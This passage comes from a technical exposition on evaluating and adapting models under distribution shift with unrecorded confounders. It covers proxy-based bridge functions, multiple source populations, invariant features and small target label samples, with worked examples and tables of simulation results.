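Their method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. For each action, the table of current observations given previous ones must also be invertible. Invertibility fails if U is drawn afresh at each step, because the previous observation then carries no information about the current U.

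Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated a clinic in which doctors' choices and patients' outcomes both depended on the doctor's mood and impression of the patient, neither of which was recorded. They raised the strength of this dependence from 0 to 1. Above 0.3, ordinary importance weighting made a new policy look better than the doctors' when it was worse, while the proxy method remained accurate. That accuracy took 10 million logged histories of only four steps each. In another environment, which they chose to expose weaknesses, the tables were nearly impossible to invert and the estimates became much noisier.

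Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, combine two bridge functions in a doubly robust estimator. One replaces the outcome model and the other replaces the weights. In the earlier treatment example, the correct weights for treated patients are 1.25 if they are severely ill and 5 if they are not. Suppose severity is unrecorded but blood oxygen follows the same pattern as above. The weights $c_1$ for low oxygen and $c_0$ for normal oxygen must satisfy

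$$0.7\,c_1 + 0.3\,c_0 = 1.25, \qquad 0.2\,c_1 + 0.8\,c_0 = 5,$$

so $c_1 = -1$ and $c_0 = 6.5$. These weights look absurd for any one patient, but they average to the correct weight within each severity group and give the true recovery rate of 70% if everyone is treated. They also raise the average squared weight from 3.1 to 8.8. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the 70% and 20% and finds the weights with a second proxy.

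Some proxies restrict which policies the analyst can evaluate. If the two proxies are the previous and current observations, the new policy can depend only on the current observation. If they are instead two independent measurements of the state at each step, the new policy can depend on the whole history except for one of the two measurements.

Bennett and Kallus tested their estimator in a sepsis simulator that left diabetes unrecorded for some patients. Each estimate used 10,000 three-step histories. The new policy's true value was −2.28, worse than the −1.80 of the policy that produced the log.

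| Method | Average estimate | Root-mean-square error | Correctly rated the new policy as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the recorded state as complete | −1.26 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Proxies, best single setting | −2.37 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Proxies, median over plausible settings | −2.46 | 0.26 | 100% |

The first row exaggerates how often ordinary methods fail, because the researchers chose the new policy by optimising the same kind of incomplete model they then used to evaluate it. The last row is the median of the estimates that fell within the range of observed rewards. The simulator had 2,880 states but only 1,440 possible observations, so it did not meet the simple condition that Bennett and Kallus give to guarantee that their equations have a solution. Their estimator did well here, but they describe high variance as a general problem, even in small examples.

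### Several source populations

The second proxy can be the population a case comes from. Suppose the auditors have no oxygen readings but have labelled scans from hospital R as well as P. Among patients with portable scans, 60% are severely ill at R, compared with 40% at P. Error rates on portable scans are 36% at P and 44% at R, and 38% of these patients at P and 52% at R later moved to intensive care. Solving the bridge equation with these figures again gives 5/7 and 1/7.

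The distribution of inputs, proxies and outcomes given U must be the same in every population, while the distribution of U must differ. Tsai and colleagues show that the analyst needs at least as many source populations as U has categories. If U is continuous, no finite number is enough in general, although a few may still give a good approximation.

In three simulated tasks with three sources each, Tsai and colleagues' method closed 59%, 77% and 22% of the gap between a model trained on the pooled sources and one trained on target labels. It failed on the chest X-rays, where the two sources had similar mixes of cases, with 10% and 20% of women's scans showing no finding. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources were too few or too similar relative to the noise.

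Other methods use only features whose relationship with Y stays the same across populations. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for such features in labelled data from several populations, while Dharmakeerthi and colleagues need outcomes from only one, the source. They penalise a linear model for using combinations of inputs whose variances and correlations differ between the source and the unlabelled target. In one of their examples, the source is rural European regions and the target is urban ones. They expect the quality of a region's institutions to be a stable predictor of its economic output, while urbanisation shifts.

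A more stable model can be less accurate. Suppose $Y = X_1 - X_2 + U + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = U + V$, where $X_1$, $U$, $V$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and $V$ has variance 1. $U$ affects $X_2$ but not $X_1$. The table compares a model that uses only $X_1$ with one fitted to both inputs in a source where $U$ has variance 4. The errors exclude the noise.

| Variance of U in the target | Error using both inputs | Error using $X_1$ alone |
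|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

The stable model is better only when U varies much more in the target than in the source. Reddy and colleagues argue more generally that invariant relationships are not enough and that models should also learn how relationships differ between populations. In their simulation of Simpson's paradox, adding summaries of each population's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles, recovered the correct direction of the relationship. Adding a proxy for U improved predictions further.

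With several labelled sources, the analyst can partly test these assumptions by leaving one source out and predicting its outcomes from the others. If the predictions fail, something assumed to be fixed has changed. Accurate predictions show only that the assumptions held among the sources, and the target could still differ.

### A few labels from the target

Even a small random sample of target outcomes allows a direct test of covariate shift. The analyst compares each outcome with the short outcome model's prediction. In the target, the average difference is

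$$E_Q[\,Y - g_s(X)\,] = \theta - \theta_s.$$

This difference is zero under covariate shift given X and otherwise equals the omitted variable bias. If g was fitted badly, the difference also includes the fitting error, so the analyst should first check g's predictions on held-out source data.

For the scan reader, the differences at Q have a standard deviation of about 48 points. With 32 labelled scans, the standard error is 8.5 points, and a test at the 5% level would detect the 12.4-point bias only about 30% of the time. Detecting the bias 80% of the time takes about 120 scans. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for covariate shift. The average difference can also be zero when errors in different groups cancel, so checking each scanner type separately is worthwhile if there are enough labels.

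The same labels can remove the estimate's bias, however wrong g is, if we add their average difference from g's predictions to the average prediction over Q's scans. With 100 labels, the standard error is 4.8 points, barely better than the 5.0 points we would get by ignoring hospital P and averaging the 100 outcomes. The audit data help so little because scanner type explains little of the variation in errors. A plain average of about 16 labelled scans from Q would have the same root-mean-square error as the weighted audit of 1,000 scans.

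This correction assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the target and that their labels are accurate. The analyst can guarantee the first by choosing the cases at random. If staff label only the scans that seem interesting, their selection introduces a new bias.

Training a model for the target with so few labels is harder because the analyst needs to learn how the whole relationship between X and Y has changed. Zeng and colleagues also compared their text encodings with standard methods that used the original columns, across 7,650 shifts between American states. The table shows how often their approach was best, counting only the shifts where the best method beat the second-best by more than one percentage point.

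| Outcome | Text encodings, no fine-tuning | Text encodings, fine-tuned on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The first column also depends on target labels, because Zeng and colleagues used 32 of them to choose each model's settings. When they had 64 labels, splitting them evenly between fine-tuning and choosing settings worked better on two of the three outcomes than using all 64 to choose settings.

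Encoding a row as text doesn't add the variables missing from it, but the researchers could also add information about each state. For public health insurance, giving the fine-tuned model a Wikipedia description of the state's economy raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by an average of 1.4 points, and by 1.7 points in the 500 pairs of states with the worst conditional shift. Because the description is the same for everyone in a state, it can help the model adjust for differences between states but not for differences in the missing variables among people within a state.
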